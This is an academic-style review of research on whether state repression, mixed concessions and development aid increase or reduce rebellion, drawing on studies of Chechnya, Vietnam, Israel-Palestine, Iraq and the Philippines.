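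Zhukov describes violence as a substitute for information. If three of every four rebel shots hit a government supporter, and only one of every four army shots hits a rebel supporter, the army must fire three times as often to inflict equal losses. It would fire 120 shots to hit 30 rebel supporters, and up to 90 shots could hit somebody else. Rebels can also exploit an army's ignorance. Lyall points out that they may attack near villages that don't support them, so that the army retaliates there and the villagers need rebel protection.

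But indiscriminate violence can also weaken rebels by emptying the countryside of the people who feed and hide them. Villagers may also blame the rebels for provoking the attacks and ask them to stop, or form militias against them, as some did in Guatemala, Kenya and Mozambique. The theory therefore doesn't settle which effect is larger.

### What comparisons across countries find

Young (2013), in *Repression, Dissent, and the Onset of Civil War*, argues that some weak states avoid civil war because they repress less. In El Salvador, the military government met growing protest in the 1970s with force. In 1975 it shot dead 15 people protesting against the Miss Universe pageant, and by 1979 the country was in a civil war that would kill more than 50,000. Across a large sample of countries, average repression rose by 26 per cent from six years before a civil war to the year before it.

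Some of that rise may be a response to rebellion that was still too small to count as civil war. *The Use of Repression as Response to Domestic Dissent* covers 149 countries from 1977 to 2002 and finds that guerrilla warfare was the only kind of dissent that made repression more likely to begin. Young estimated linked equations to allow for influence in both directions, and reports that the model predicts civil war better than earlier ones. The model is useful for forecasting, but repression could help predict civil war without being its main cause.

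Denying people rights seems to have a different effect from killing them. In *Give Me Liberty, or Give Me Death!*, Jakobsen and de Soysa (2009) studied restrictions on social, political and economic rights between 1981 and 2004. They found that these restrictions had no direct effect on civil war. Ethnically diverse countries faced a higher risk of civil war, but restrictions reduced it. They conclude that the opportunity to mobilise drives civil war more than grievance over rights does. This finding is compatible with the idea that indiscriminate killing recruits rebels, because restrictions can prevent people from organising while leaving those who obey fairly safe. Some of this peace may also reflect fear of what the government would do to protesters.

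The best cross-national evidence on killing comes from data on ethnic groups. *Civilian Victimization and Ethnic Civil War* (Cederman, Schubiger and colleagues, 2019) uses records of government forces killing unarmed civilians because of their ethnicity between 1989 and 2013. It compares a targeted group's risk of armed conflict in the year after such killings with the risk for otherwise similar groups.

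| History of the group | Yearly risk of a new low-intensity conflict without ethnic killings | Risk after ethnic killings |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier conflict | 0.9% | 4.6% |
| Earlier conflict | 2.3% | 2.1% |

The risk of rebellion was about five times as high after ethnic killings for groups that had never fought the government, but hardly changed for groups that had. Cederman and colleagues suggest that a first wave of killing brings recruits to small armed organisations and discredits moderates, whereas after a war the radicals are already armed and most people have chosen a side. In Sri Lanka, for example, state-sponsored riots in 1983 killed thousands of Tamils and brought a surge of recruits to several small rebel groups. The Tamil Tigers later dominated the rebellion and controlled recruitment more tightly.

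Once a war was under way, the effect of ethnic killings was less clear. They raised the estimated chance that a high-intensity war would continue at that level from 14.7 to 20.5 per cent, but the evidence for this was weaker. They did not make small conflicts more likely to grow. Cederman and colleagues acknowledge that governments may target the groups most likely to rebel, in which case part of the fivefold difference would exist without any killings.

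### Shelling in Chechnya and bombing in Vietnam

Studies within a single war can better isolate the effects of repression, because which villages an army hits is sometimes a matter of chance. The two best-known studies of this kind reach opposite conclusions.

Lyall studied 159 Russian artillery strikes on populated places in Chechnya between June 2000 and December 2005. About 71 per cent came from a base at Shali, where Russian doctrine called for firing at random times to keep rebels off balance, without evidence that any were present. Lyall attributes most of the rest, from the base at Khankala, to drunkenness and accidents. The guns hit 73 of the 147 settlements within range at least once. For each strike, Lyall paired the shelled village with one similar in size, poverty, altitude, number of recent rebel attacks and Russian sweeps, and other respects.

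In the 90 days after a strike, average rebel attacks fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled villages and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. The fall was larger in the shelled villages by 0.51 attacks, or 24 per cent of the starting average. Lyall found no sign that the violence had moved to neighbouring villages, where attacks fell by about 7 per cent near shelled villages and 6 per cent near the others. Strikes that killed people were also followed by fewer attacks, which is hard to explain if revenge was the main response.

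The shelling's military benefit was small compared with the number of people it killed. Lyall estimates that it prevented about 81 attacks, which would have killed about 71 soldiers and allied militiamen. The strikes killed at least 265 people in and around the villages, nearly four for each soldier or militiaman saved.

Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, found the reverse in South Vietnam. From 1969, US advisers answered 169 questions about conditions in each hamlet. A computer turned the answers into scores from 1 to 5, rounded them, and combined them into a single security grade. Because of the rounding, two nearly identical hamlets could receive different grades, for example if one scored 4.49 on some topic and the other 4.51. Military planners saw only the final grade and were more likely to bomb hamlets with a lower one.

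Dell and Querubin compared hamlets just below and just above these cut-offs. The two groups had been similar beforehand. In the following quarter, the share of months with bombing or shelling was 5.4 percentage points higher in the lower-graded hamlets, against an average of 28 per cent. In 1969, when the computer produced grades but nobody sent them to planners, a lower grade did not lead to more bombing.

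Compared with no bombing, an average amount made a hamlet 27 percentage points more likely to be in a village with a guerrilla squad of the Viet Cong, the communist rebels. It also made an active Viet Cong political organisation 25 points more likely and tax collection by the local government 25 points less likely. Bombing worsened security, which lowered the hamlet's next security grade and brought more bombing.

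These estimates are imprecise. A lower grade changed the frequency of bombing over the rest of the war by only 4.4 points, so the comparison with no bombing scales up a small difference about sixfold. The margin of error for the guerrilla squads runs from about 5 to 49 points. The outcome closest to Lyall's, the chance of a rebel attack, rose by 9 points, but its margin of error just includes zero.

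### How both results can hold

The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Lyall counted only attacks, and a village can gain a guerrilla squad without suffering more attacks for a while. The length of the follow-up probably matters less, because Dell and Querubin found that a combined measure of hamlet security had already worsened in the quarter after the bombing.

The rebels in Chechnya and Vietnam also differed. Lyall expects indiscriminate violence to work best against rebels who depend on local people and have little outside help, because they can't ignore villagers who beg them to stop. Chechen rebels mostly organised by village, and their numbers fell from at least 10,000 at the start of the war to between 500 and 750 by 2005. The Viet Cong had an established political organisation and allies abroad, including Soviet observers who warned them when US bombers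 were heading for their headquarters.

Dell and Querubin suggest that people may react more strongly to casualties caused by a foreign power, and many Vietnamese saw the United States as the successor to imperial France. This can't be the whole explanation, since many Chechens also regarded Russia as a foreign power. Vietnamese villagers also had little chance of avoiding the bombs by cooperating. US leaflets told them to make the Viet Cong leave, but unarmed villagers had no obvious way to force out armed guerrillas.

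Neither study shows what would have happened if the armies had never shelled or bombed civilians. People in Chechen villages that escaped a particular strike still lived within range of the guns and knew what had happened nearby. If the shelling angered people all over Chechnya, attacks would have risen in shelled and unshelled villages alike, and a comparison between them would miss that increase. The Vietnam comparison has the same weakness, though it could miss either an increase or a decrease.

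A second comparison in Vietnam is between US Army and Marine tactics. The Army relied on heavy firepower in its region, while the Marines in the region to the north favoured small units that lived in villages and worked with local forces. Hamlets just on the Marines' side of the boundary suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks than those just on the Army's side, and their residents thought better of both the Americans and their own government. Close contact with residents could have given the Marines the information they needed to choose targets selectively. But the Marines also ran development projects, and Dell and Querubin can't separate the effects.

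### The threshold above which violence deters

Zhukov offers a theory that could reconcile backlash and deterrence. Civilians caught between two armed sides support whichever side makes them safer. As the government uses more force, rebels respond with more of their own, as far as their fighters and supplies allow. If the government can escalate beyond that point, rebels lose people faster than they can replace them, and civilians stop helping them. Rebel violence should therefore rise with government violence up to some threshold and then collapse.

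Zhukov tested this on 14 districts of Chechnya between 2000 and 2012, using reports from Memorial, a Russian human rights organisation. The reports covered about 35,000 acts of government violence and 9,500 of rebel violence. Because governments use more force in difficult places, Zhukov weighted each district-month to reduce the resulting bias, then fitted two models, one that assumes a smooth curve and one that allows a sudden break.

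| Government operations in a month | Rebel attacks the next month, smooth curve | Rebel attacks the next month, sudden break |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |
| 100 | 18 | 26 |
| 187, at the break | – | 297, falling to under 20 |
| 250 | Fewer than 1 | Under 20 |

Both models predict that force is counterproductive even at levels far above the average of 17 operations a month. The predicted peak in rebel attacks is doubtful. The second model puts it at 297 attacks a month, but no district in the data had more than 64. Months with more than 187 operations were also rare, so the evidence that force deters rebels comes from a few extreme cases.

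An arrest and an air strike each count as one operation, so these figures don't show how many people a government would have to kill to reach the threshold. They also don't separate selective from indiscriminate force, so a month with 250 operations could consist mostly of arrests based on good information.

Zhukov then repeated the analysis with four datasets that together cover 71 countries. As government violence increased, rebel violence rose and then fell in 60 to 96 per cent of countries, depending on the dataset and the model. In 2 to 12 per cent, rebel violence kept rising. The adjustment for selection bias was weaker than in the Chechnya analysis, and the analysis left out countries where government violence varied too little to trace a curve.

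The estimated threshold varies widely between models. In countries with an unusually large number of secret police agencies, the typical turning point is 5.7 standard deviations above the average monthly level of government violence in the model with a smooth curve, and 1.3 in the model with a sudden break. In other countries, the figures are 11.5 and 3.9. The lower thresholds in countries with many agencies fit the idea that better information reduces the force a government needs, but these governments also differ from others in many other ways.

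Zhukov argues that neither side knows how much the other can endure until they have fought, so a government that escalates in the hope of crossing the threshold may stop short and leave the rebellion larger than before. The same uncertainty makes the theory hard to refute, because whenever heavy repression fails to deter, one can reply that the threshold was higher. This reply is available even for South Vietnam, where the United States dropped about 500 pounds of bombs and other explosives for every inhabitant and the bombing still strengthened the Viet Cong.

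Even where overwhelming force worked, it killed many people. Lyall estimates that the second Chechen war, which began in 1999, had killed 15,000 to 25,000 civilians and at least 5,000 Russian soldiers by the time of the study. About 5,000 more people had disappeared after Russian forces or their allies seized them. Chechnya's population was small, so a similar campaign in a large country could kill many times as many people.

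### Short-term quiet and lasting peace

Much of the evidence for deterrence covers only weeks or months. Zhukov's models predict rebel attacks in the following month, and Lyall's comparison ends after 90 days. Lyall checked for slower retaliation and found that the first rebel attack after a strike, if there was one, usually came within two weeks. But that doesn't rule out people joining a rebellion years later, and Lyall warns against drawing conclusions about how wars end. Siroky, in *Random or Retributive?*, accepts that indiscriminate violence reduced attacks in the places it hit, at least in the short term, but argues that this doesn't make it effective, because researchers have neglected when and where the response comes.

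Civilian deaths caused by counterinsurgent forces in Afghanistan were associated with more rebel violence over the next six weeks to six months, according to work that Dell and Querubin cite. The same research found no such link in Iraq. Slower reactions are harder to measure but appear in individual cases. Rørbæk describes how the police killing of unarmed protesters in Soweto in 1976 persuaded many black South Africans that armed resistance was justified. The armed wing of the African National Congress stepped up its guerrilla campaign in the early 1980s.

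People who are afraid to rebel may also be waiting for the government to weaken. In 1941, German soldiers razed the Russian village of Liakhovo after partisans destroyed a German convoy. The number of partisan bands in the region then rose from 39 to 74. Lyall, drawing on the historian Alexander Hill, attributes this rise to existing bands splitting up because large groups had become too dangerous, not to an immediate backlash. For its first two years, German repression would have looked successful. It held down partisan attacks in the region until autumn 1943, when people could see that Germany was losing the war. By 1944, more than 24,000 local people had joined the partisans.

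If repression sets off a first war, the risk of another can outlast the repression. In Cederman and colleagues' data, groups that had fought before were more likely to fight again, even when the government was not killing their civilians. The first war may not explain the whole difference, because groups with more deep-rooted disputes may be more likely to fight in the first place and to fight again.

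Zhukov argues that a government that wins by coercion must keep coercing. The main example is Chechnya, where violence returned in the 1990s after two centuries of Russian and Soviet efforts to suppress it, including forced disarmament and mass deportation. Governments also tend to have more secret police agencies after a recent civil conflict than after a long peace, and the number starts to fall only about 40 years after the fighting ends.

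These agencies seem to help rulers stay in power. More than 75 per cent of governments that created new ones after a conflict were still in place 50 years later, compared with 47 per cent of those that did not. But Zhukov counts any large change in a country's democracy score as the end of a regime, so a dictatorship that became a peaceful democracy would count as a failure. The figures also don't measure whether peace lasted, since a regime can survive another civil war.

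## Mixed responses and how dissidents change tactics

Repression can change dissidents' tactics as well as how much they dissent. If the police beat people at every march, the organisers may give up or turn to bombs. Switching from one form of action to another because the state has changed the risks or rewards of the first is called tactical substitution. *Deterrence or Escalation?* (Lichbach 1987) used the idea to explain why some studies found that repression reduces dissent and others found that it increases dissent.

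### Choosing between marches and attacks

Lichbach assumes that an opposition group chooses its tactics rationally, and derives three predictions. Repressing peaceful dissent reduces it but increases violent dissent. Whether total dissent rises or falls depends on what the government concedes to the group. Consistent policies of concession and repression reduce dissent, and inconsistent ones increase it.

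In an invented example, all three predictions follow from one calculation. A group wants ten schools that teach in its language and values each at 50. It can march or attack government buildings. It loses 2 from each march, or 8 if the police beat the marchers, and 3 from each attack. The government opens a school after a certain number of marches or attacks, and the group uses whichever tactic gets it a school with the smaller total loss.

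| Government policy | Cost of a school by marching | Cost of a school by attacking | What the group does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concedes slowly, leaves marchers alone | 5 × 2 = 10 | 10 × 3 = 30 | 50 marches |
| Concedes slowly, beats marchers | 5 × 8 = 40 | 10 × 3 = 30 | 100 attacks |
| Beats marchers, concedes faster to attacks | 5 × 8 = 40 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 40 attacks |
| Concedes at once to marches, never to attacks | 1 × 2 = 2 | Attacks win nothing | 10 marches |
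| Concedes to nobody | Marches win nothing | Attacks win nothing | Nothing |

Once the police start beating marchers, the group replaces its 50 marches with 100 attacks. If the government also gives in to violence more quickly, the group needs only 40 attacks. A researcher who counted marches and attacks together would find that repression doubled dissent in the first case and cut it by a fifth in the second, although the group switched from marches to attacks in both. Under these two policies the government still offers schools, so the group has a reason to go on, but getting them peacefully is now harder than getting them by violence. The last two policies are consistent, and dissent is low under both.

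The example assumes that a group that can win nothing does nothing, but people also take up arms out of anger, for revenge or for protection. It also assumes that the group can switch tactics freely, though many people who would join a march would never plant a bomb. In *Protest, Deterrence and Escalation*, Pierskalla objects that Lichbach lets only the opposition choose and treats the government's policy as fixed. A government that expected attacks might stop beating marchers.

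Still, some dissidents have explained their decisions in much the same way. At his trial in 1964, Nelson Mandela defended the African National Congress's turn to armed resistance by arguing that the government had met its peaceful demands with force, as Rørbæk recounts. In Northern Ireland, police and army brutality led supporters of peaceful civil rights protests to support the Irish Republican Army. Its young recruits from that time were called "Sixty-niners", after the violence of 1969. Rørbæk argues more generally in *Ethnic exclusion and civil resistance campaigns* (2016) that violent repression makes peaceful campaigns riskier and less likely to succeed than armed ones.

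### Which mixtures are inconsistent

Nearly every government both concedes and represses, so an inconsistent response must mean more than using both. A government that negotiates with strike organisers and jails people who plant bombs is responding consistently, because dissidents can predict how it will treat each tactic and the peaceful one brings better results.

Mixing accommodation and repression over time is harder to judge. If a government grants autonomy one year and revokes it the next, dissidents can't tell what a peaceful campaign will gain them. But if a government promises to lift a curfew when attacks stop, and then does so, it has followed the same rule throughout.

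A mixed response sometimes comes from confusion, when different parts of the state respond differently to the same act. For example, a minister might invite protest leaders to talks, and the police might arrest them on the way. The jailing of councillors for using an autonomy law is another example if parliament passed the law in good faith and the police ignored it.

*Buying Time*, a study of unpopular economic reforms under autocrats, describes how some governments deliberately make temporary concessions, withdrawing a reform until protests subside and then reintroducing it. If this works, inconsistency over time can reduce dissent at least once, though protesters who have seen the tactic before may be slower to go home the next time.

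### Following events in order

Yearly totals are a poor test of tactical substitution because they don't show the order of events. Moore (1998), in *Repression and Dissent*, used sequences of events from Peru and Sri Lanka instead. The results supported Lichbach, as dissidents responded to repression by switching from peaceful action to violence or from violence to peaceful action. If that is right, repression aimed only at violence can push dissidents towards peaceful protest. But both countries had major insurgencies, and the pattern may differ where dissidents have no armed organisation to join.

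Moore also tested two rival theories and found no support for either. One, from Dipak Gupta, was that the effect of repression depends on the type of regime. The other, from Karen Rasler, was that repression deters dissent at first and provokes it later.

*Moving Beyond Deterrence* (Dugan and Chenoweth 2012) reports that Rasler found that pattern in the Iranian Revolution. On 8 September 1978, Iranian forces fired on demonstrators in Tehran and killed many of them. Larger protests soon followed, and strikes spread across the country, as Shadmehr and Boleslavsky recount. Rasler's 1996 study also found that mixing concessions with repression increased opposition activity, as Lichbach predicts. However, the study covers a single revolution, and a movement that could fill the streets of a capital may react to shootings differently from rural guerrillas.

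Carey's *The Dynamic Relationship between Protest and Repression* used daily data from nine countries in Latin America and Africa. In most cases where protest led to repression, repression also led to protest, and the reaction was strongest within the first four days. Dissidents also cooperated after the state did, but this link was weaker.

Governments also change their responses. *State Concessions and Protest Mobilization in Authoritarian Regimes* (Leuschner and Hellmeier 2024) describes later work in which Moore argued that governments turn to repression when concessions fail to calm protesters. A government that drops each response that fails will alternate between concession and repression for as long as protest lasts, while one whose first response worked has no reason to switch. Inconsistent responses would then appear mostly where dissent persisted, even if inconsistency had no effect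 on dissent.

### Israeli conciliation and Palestinian attacks

Dugan and Chenoweth measured conciliation and repression in the same conflict. They used a computer program to find Israeli actions towards Palestinians in about 243,000 Reuters reports from June 1987 to December 2004, and research assistants corrected its mistakes. Dugan and Chenoweth graded each action from 1 (a full concession) to 7 (deadly repression), then compared the number of actions in one month with the number of Palestinian attacks on Israeli targets in the next, controlling for attacks in the previous four months.

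Repressive actions were never associated with fewer attacks. During the Second Intifada, the violent uprising that began in 2000, they were associated with more. Over the whole period, attacks increased with the number of conciliatory actions in a month up to about eight, then decreased beyond that. The increase could be due to chance, but the evidence for the decrease is stronger.

The published coefficients imply about 21 per cent more attacks after a month with eight conciliatory actions than after a month with none. The expected number of attacks returns to the level for a month with none only at about 16 conciliatory actions, roughly twice Israel's monthly average. During the Second Intifada, by contrast, attacks fell steadily as conciliatory actions increased.

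Lichbach's model offers one explanation for the curve. Repressive actions outnumbered conciliatory ones by more than two to one, so months with a few conciliatory actions usually had mixed responses. However, the regressions estimate the effects of conciliation and repression separately, and don't test whether conciliation works less well alongside repression. Israel may also have been more conciliatory when it expected calm.

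The category of conciliatory actions includes praising Palestinians and agreeing to hold talks as well as withdrawing from a town, so many of the actions in it were not concessions. The study also leaves out 1993, the year of the first Oslo agreement, because the firm that collected the records of attacks lost that year's boxes.

### Fifteen routes to civil war

Case studies can follow the steps from peaceful demands to war more closely. *Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* covers 15 ethnic groups that were excluded from state power and first took part in a major civil war between 1991 and 2021. For each group, it examines whether members had mobilised against their exclusion before the war and whether the government had rejected their demands.

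| What preceded the war | Groups |
|---|---|
| Indiscriminate repression and no real concession | Indigenous groups in Nepal, Albanians in Serbia-Montenegro, Armenians in Azerbaijan, Fur in Sudan, Tutsi Banyamulenge in Zaire, Murle in South Sudan |
| An inconsistent mix of concession and rejection | Abkhaz in Georgia, Chechens in Russia, Serbs in Bosnia |
| Armed conflict that itself caused the exclusion | Pashtuns, Tajiks and Uzbeks in Afghanistan, Hutu in Rwanda, Lari and Bakongo in Congo-Brazzaville, Sunni Arabs in Iraq |

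Nepal's government launched a police operation against left-wing radicals in Indigenous districts in November 1995. The police made random arrests, tortured and raped people, and killed some of them, and support for the Maoist rebels grew. The police had no counterinsurgency training and little information about who the radicals were. Sudan's government relied on Arab militias and let them kill with impunity, so it may not have controlled how much violence they used. One rebel commander in Darfur said his people had organised because they were fighting for their lives.

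Chechnya is the clearest example of an inconsistent response. In 1991 Boris Yeltsin's Russian government supported Dzhokhar Dudayev, the Chechen separatist leader, as an ally against the old Soviet elite. When Dudayev declared full independence in November, Yeltsin proclaimed martial law and flew in paratroopers. But Russia still belonged to the Soviet Union, whose president, Mikhail Gorbachev, opposed a bloody operation and ordered the army to stay neutral. The paratroopers surrendered to Dudayev's forces without a fight. Chechnya was independent in practice from December 1991 until the autumn of 1994, when Russia invaded to regain control.

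Yeltsin's early support had helped the separatists organise, and martial law gave them reason to think they would have to fight for independence. The response to the separatists was inconsistent partly because two governments were giving orders.

In Georgia and Bosnia, governments made larger offers that didn't last. Georgia rejected an Abkhaz declaration of independence in 1990, then agreed to give the Abkhaz most of the seats in the regional parliament, although they were less than a fifth of the region's population. The deal collapsed amid infighting among Georgians, and Georgian troops invaded in August 1992. In Bosnia, Alija Izetbegović, who chaired the presidency, first rejected Serb attempts to partition the country. In early 1992 he agreed to give each ethnic community its own territorial units, then withdrew from the agreement. The Bosnian Serbs went to war that April with support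 from the Yugoslav Army.

All three wars took place as communist states were breaking up, and the break-up could explain both the inconsistency and the war, because a government that is falling apart can't keep to one policy and is easier to fight. In Chechnya and Abkhazia, full-scale war began when government troops invaded, so a model of how dissidents choose tactics explains only part of what happened. The article cites similar responses before other rebellions, including the French, Mexican and Russian revolutions, but these examples were chosen because a revolution followed.

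The distinction between pure repression and a mixed response can also depend on the starting date. The article treats Kosovo's Albanians as a group that received no concessions, and traces their rebellion to the repression that followed mass protests in 1981. Over the next eight years, the authorities arrested or interrogated more than 500,000 people, about half the adult Albanian population. But Kosovo kept its autonomy for most of that time, so a researcher could reasonably call the response mixed.

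In the six cases where conflict came first, exclusion could not have been the original cause. Tajik and Uzbek forces, for example, had captured Kabul in 1992 and were already at war when they lost the city and power to the Taliban in 1996. Sunni insurgents in Iraq were fighting by mid-2003, more than a year before the main Sunni Arab party left the cabinet. Exclusion may still have given these groups a reason to keep fighting. In the article's rerun of an earlier statistical analysis without the ambiguous cases, the link between exclusion and civil war is somewhat weaker but remains.

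Because all 15 of the study's cases ended in war, they cannot show how likely war is after any of these responses. Suppose three governments that responded inconsistently to excluded groups during this period faced a civil war. The risk would be 1 per cent if 300 governments had responded that way and 50 per cent if only six had, but the study's 15 cases would look the same in both situations.

The study would also have difficulty showing that real concessions failed. A group that rebelled after winning a substantial concession would be evidence against the theory that exclusion caused the war. But the article acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether an offer was sincere, so such a case is unlikely to be counted against the theory unless the group had already entered the government.

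### What separated groups that fought from groups that did not

*Repression and refuge* (Lindemann and Wimmer 2018) compares 58 ethnic groups at high risk of conflict, which avoids the problem of studying only wars. All were politically excluded, lived in poor countries, were concentrated in one area and made up a substantial part of the population. Only 25 experienced violent conflict.

Lindemann and Wimmer used qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for combinations of conditions shared by cases with the same outcome. They found that groups went to war when the state responded to their early protests with indiscriminate violence and its opponents had a refuge, inside the country or across a border, where they could organise armed resistance.

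This supports the evidence from the six cases of repression without concession, and adds that some repressed groups don't rebel because they have nowhere to organise. The combination doesn't include an inconsistent response, so the evidence that indiscriminate violence separates groups that fight from similar groups that don't is stronger than the evidence that inconsistency does. The method still can't rule out an unmeasured difference, such as a group's strength, that made the state more violent and war more likely.

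### How concessions alone can lead to escalation

Unrest can also increase after a concession when the government has not repressed anyone. Leuschner and Hellmeier studied 2,587 anti-government protests in 18 autocracies between 1991 and 2012. They grouped protests into episodes if they took place in the same area within a week of each other, then compared weeks in which the government made a concession with weeks in which it did not. Each concession was associated with about 40 per cent more protests in the following week.

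Most of these concessions did not change policy. Governments fully met the protesters' demands in fewer than 2 per cent of cases, and the most common response counted as a concession was neutral, such as asking a third party to help. Longer protests also have more time to win a concession. To reduce this problem, Leuschner and Hellmeier compared changes in protest before and after the first concession with changes elsewhere. They estimated an increase of 0.38 protests a week, with a margin of error that just includes zero.

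Protest can increase without an increase in rebellion. If peaceful protest wins concessions, people have a reason to keep protesting peacefully, including some who might otherwise have taken up arms. Leuschner and Hellmeier suggest that concessions might increase protest in the short term but still prevent a revolution.

There is little evidence that concessions make protesters ask for more by raising their expectations. Demands were more varied and changeable in weeks when governments conceded, but the data don't show which came first. In Hong Kong in 2019, protesters at first demanded only that the government withdraw a bill allowing extradition to mainland China. Before it did so, they added other demands, including an investigation into police violence and popular elections, and they kept protesting after the withdrawal. Because the new demands came before the concession, delay and police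 violence explain them better.

Hong Kong's protesters also feared that the authorities would revive the bill later, and a security law introduced in 2020 did allow extradition to the mainland. Leuschner and Hellmeier point out that restarting protests is harder than sustaining them, so people who distrust a government have reason to stay on the streets after it concedes. This is the commitment problem in a peaceful setting, though they could not test it directly. They found no sign that the effect of concessions varied with the type of autocracy.

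There is somewhat more evidence that a concession can signal weakness. Bormann and Savun found that other excluded groups became more likely to rebel after a government granted autonomy to one that had fought for it. However, governments that concede may already be weak. Most of the concessions in Leuschner and Hellmeier's data came from interim regimes, which would have looked vulnerable whatever they offered. Neither study separates the effect of what a concession signals from the effect of the government's existing weakness.

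A concession can also give a challenger resources to use in a later fight, as control of a regional parliament did for the Abkhaz. The evidence for this comes mainly from individual cases, but one cross-national study that Leuschner and Hellmeier cite is at least compatible with it. It found that new democratic institutions under autocrats raised the risk of mass mobilisation against the ruler while reducing the risk of a coup.

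Finkel and Gehlbach give a different explanation, that weak states promise reforms they can't carry out. Such a state often relies on local elites to implement a reform, and these elites may stand to lose from it. The people the reform was meant to help then expect a change that never comes. Finkel and Gehlbach's main example is the emancipation of Russia's serfs in 1861, after which unrest among the former serfs increased. If they are right, even a sincere offer can provoke rebellion, and a government's ability to deliver matters as much as how much it concedes.

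None of these effects is inevitable. Leuschner and Hellmeier cite a study of the Zapatista movement in Mexico that found no increase in protest after the government made procedural concessions. In Kyrgyzstan, concessions stopped protests from spreading even when the concessions were unrelated to the original complaint.

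## Aid, jobs and public services as counterinsurgency

A government can also try to win over the civilians on whom rebels depend by building roads, offering jobs or giving cash to poor families. Soldiers call this winning "hearts and minds". Such aid is usually co-optation rather than a concession, because it rarely gives rebels what they are fighting for, such as power or territory. Its effects are easier to test than those of autonomy or power-sharing.

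### Four ways aid could affect violence

The oldest idea about how aid might reduce violence is that people who receive a clinic or a water supply feel grateful, think better of the government and stop supporting the rebels. If so, violence should fall wherever aid improves people's lives.

Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2011), in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, emphasise information instead. Some civilians know who the rebels are, and a well-armed government can prevent attacks if somebody tells it. In their model, a community informs on the rebels if the value of government services plus the harm from rebel violence exceeds the community's preference for rebel rule. Suppose this preference is worth 10. If services are worth 6, rebels can do up to 4 of harm before people inform on them. If services are worth 8, the limit falls to 2. Better services therefore restrain rebels even if nobody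 likes the government more. Services count only if people would lose them under rebel control, so a road that stays open whoever is in charge makes no difference.

Jobs and cash could also raise the income that people give up by fighting. A labourer who earns 3 a day on a farm may join rebels who pay 4, but not if a public works scheme pays 5. A cash grant has this effect only if the family loses it when a son leaves to fight.

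Finally, aid can be worth seizing. In Baghdad in 2006, a US battalion paid for rubbish collection, and the trucks soon came under attack. The battalion commander learned that the attackers were criminals working for a rival firm that wanted the contract.

| Mechanism | Effect on violence | When the effect should be largest |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | Falls | When aid clearly improves people's lives |
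| Information from civilians | Falls, perhaps after a burst of raids on rebels | When troops can act on tips, and services depend on government control |
| A higher wage to forgo by fighting | Falls | When work is scarce |
| Resources worth seizing | Rises | After money or goods arrive, if they are easy to steal |

The three peaceful mechanisms also give rebels a motive for violence. If rebels expect to lose recruits or be exposed to informers because of a project, they may attack before it starts, which resembles the commitment problem.

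### Reconstruction money in Iraq

From March 2003 to the end of 2007, the United States spent at least $29 billion on rebuilding Iraq. Berman and colleagues focused on roughly $3 billion that went mainly through the Commander's Emergency Response Program (CERP), which let US officers pay for local projects. They compared this spending with attacks on coalition and Iraqi forces in 104 districts in each half-year from 2004 to 2008.

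Officers spent the most where they expected trouble, so simply comparing districts makes the spending look harmful. Comparing changes within each district instead suggests that the spending helped.

| Comparison | Attacks per 100,000 people for each extra dollar per head |
|---|---|
| Across districts, 2004–08 | 2.13 more |
| Changes within districts, 2004–08 | 0.95 fewer |
| Changes within districts, allowing for trends, 2004–06 | 0.40 more, indistinguishable from zero |
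| Changes within districts, allowing for trends, 2007–08 | 1.59 fewer |
| The same for projects of up to $50,000, 2004–08 | 6.06 fewer |
| The same for larger CERP projects, 2004–08 | 1.01 fewer |

The estimate for 2007 and 2008 implies that preventing one attack cost about $63,000. Violence averaged 58.6 attacks per 100,000 people every half-year. Preventing that many at the same rate would cost $37 a head, about three and a half times what CERP and similar programmes spent. The other 90 per cent of reconstruction money had no detectable benefit.

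Berman and colleagues attribute the improvement in 2007 to new tactics. US troops left large bases for small outposts among the population, where they could learn what people needed. Small projects may have worked better for a similar reason, since local officers could approve them without asking distant superiors. The results are much the same when Baghdad, where many of the extra troops went, is excluded, so troop numbers alone probably don't explain the improvement.

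But officers did not assign the money at random. Local leaders in Anbar province had turned against foreign militants in 2006, and violence in Sunni areas began to fall before US tactics changed nationwide. If officers found it easier to start projects where such leaders were already cooperating, part of the apparent benefit came from those local alliances. The regressions control for different yearly trends in Sunni areas, but not for every local deal.

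The Iraqi evidence gives little support to the idea that jobs keep people from fighting. Districts with higher unemployment had somewhat fewer attacks. Hanson, Iyengar and Monten, whom Berman and colleagues cite, argue that CERP spending created short-term work but left the total number of attacks almost unchanged. Rebels instead moved from attacks that needed many fighters to ones that needed more equipment.

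### Village projects and cash in the Philippines

Two anti-poverty programmes in the Philippines seem to have had opposite effects on violence, although the same government department ran both in similar regions at about the same time. One, KALAHI-CIDSS, gave municipalities about $6,000 per village for small projects, such as roads, that residents chose at a series of meetings. Only the poorest quarter of municipalities in each participating province qualified.

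*Aid Under Fire* (Crost, Johnston and Felter 2014) compared municipalities just inside the programme's eligibility limit with those just outside it. Military records showed no difference between the two groups before the programme. The article's 2012 draft found that eligibility then added between 0.07 and 0.11 casualties a month per municipality over three years, compared with a sample average of 0.078. If the effect was the same in all 184 participating municipalities, the programme caused between 470 and 720 extra casualties.

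Most of the increase came in the six months of preparation before any money arrived, when municipalities could still pull out. Insurgents started most of the violence, and government forces suffered most of the casualties. Attacks by communist rebels and Moro separatists increased, while attacks by criminal gangs did not. This looks more like sabotage than looting, since looters would have waited for the money and gang attacks would probably have increased too. The data are also consistent with insurgents attacking early to extort payments from officials.

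A study by Arcand and colleagues, based on newspaper reports, found instead that the same programme reduced casualties in at least one of the country's conflicts. However, its data contained far fewer incidents than the military's records.

The other programme paid poor families between $200 and $370 a year if their children went to school and were vaccinated. The World Bank randomly chose 65 villages to start in 2009 and 65 to wait until 2011. Crost, Felter and Johnston (2014), in *Conditional Cash Transfers, Civil Conflict and Insurgent Influence*, found that villages receiving cash had 0.10 to 0.12 fewer conflict incidents a year. The military also rated insurgent influence lower in those villages.

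Randomisation makes this a strong design, but violence was rare, and the effect amounts to about seven incidents a year across the 65 villages. It also seems to have been larger in 2009 than in 2010. The study's published version (2016) reports the decrease for the first nine months and can't rule out that insurgents moved to the villages without cash. Each attack that moved would widen the gap between the two groups of villages by two without changing the total.

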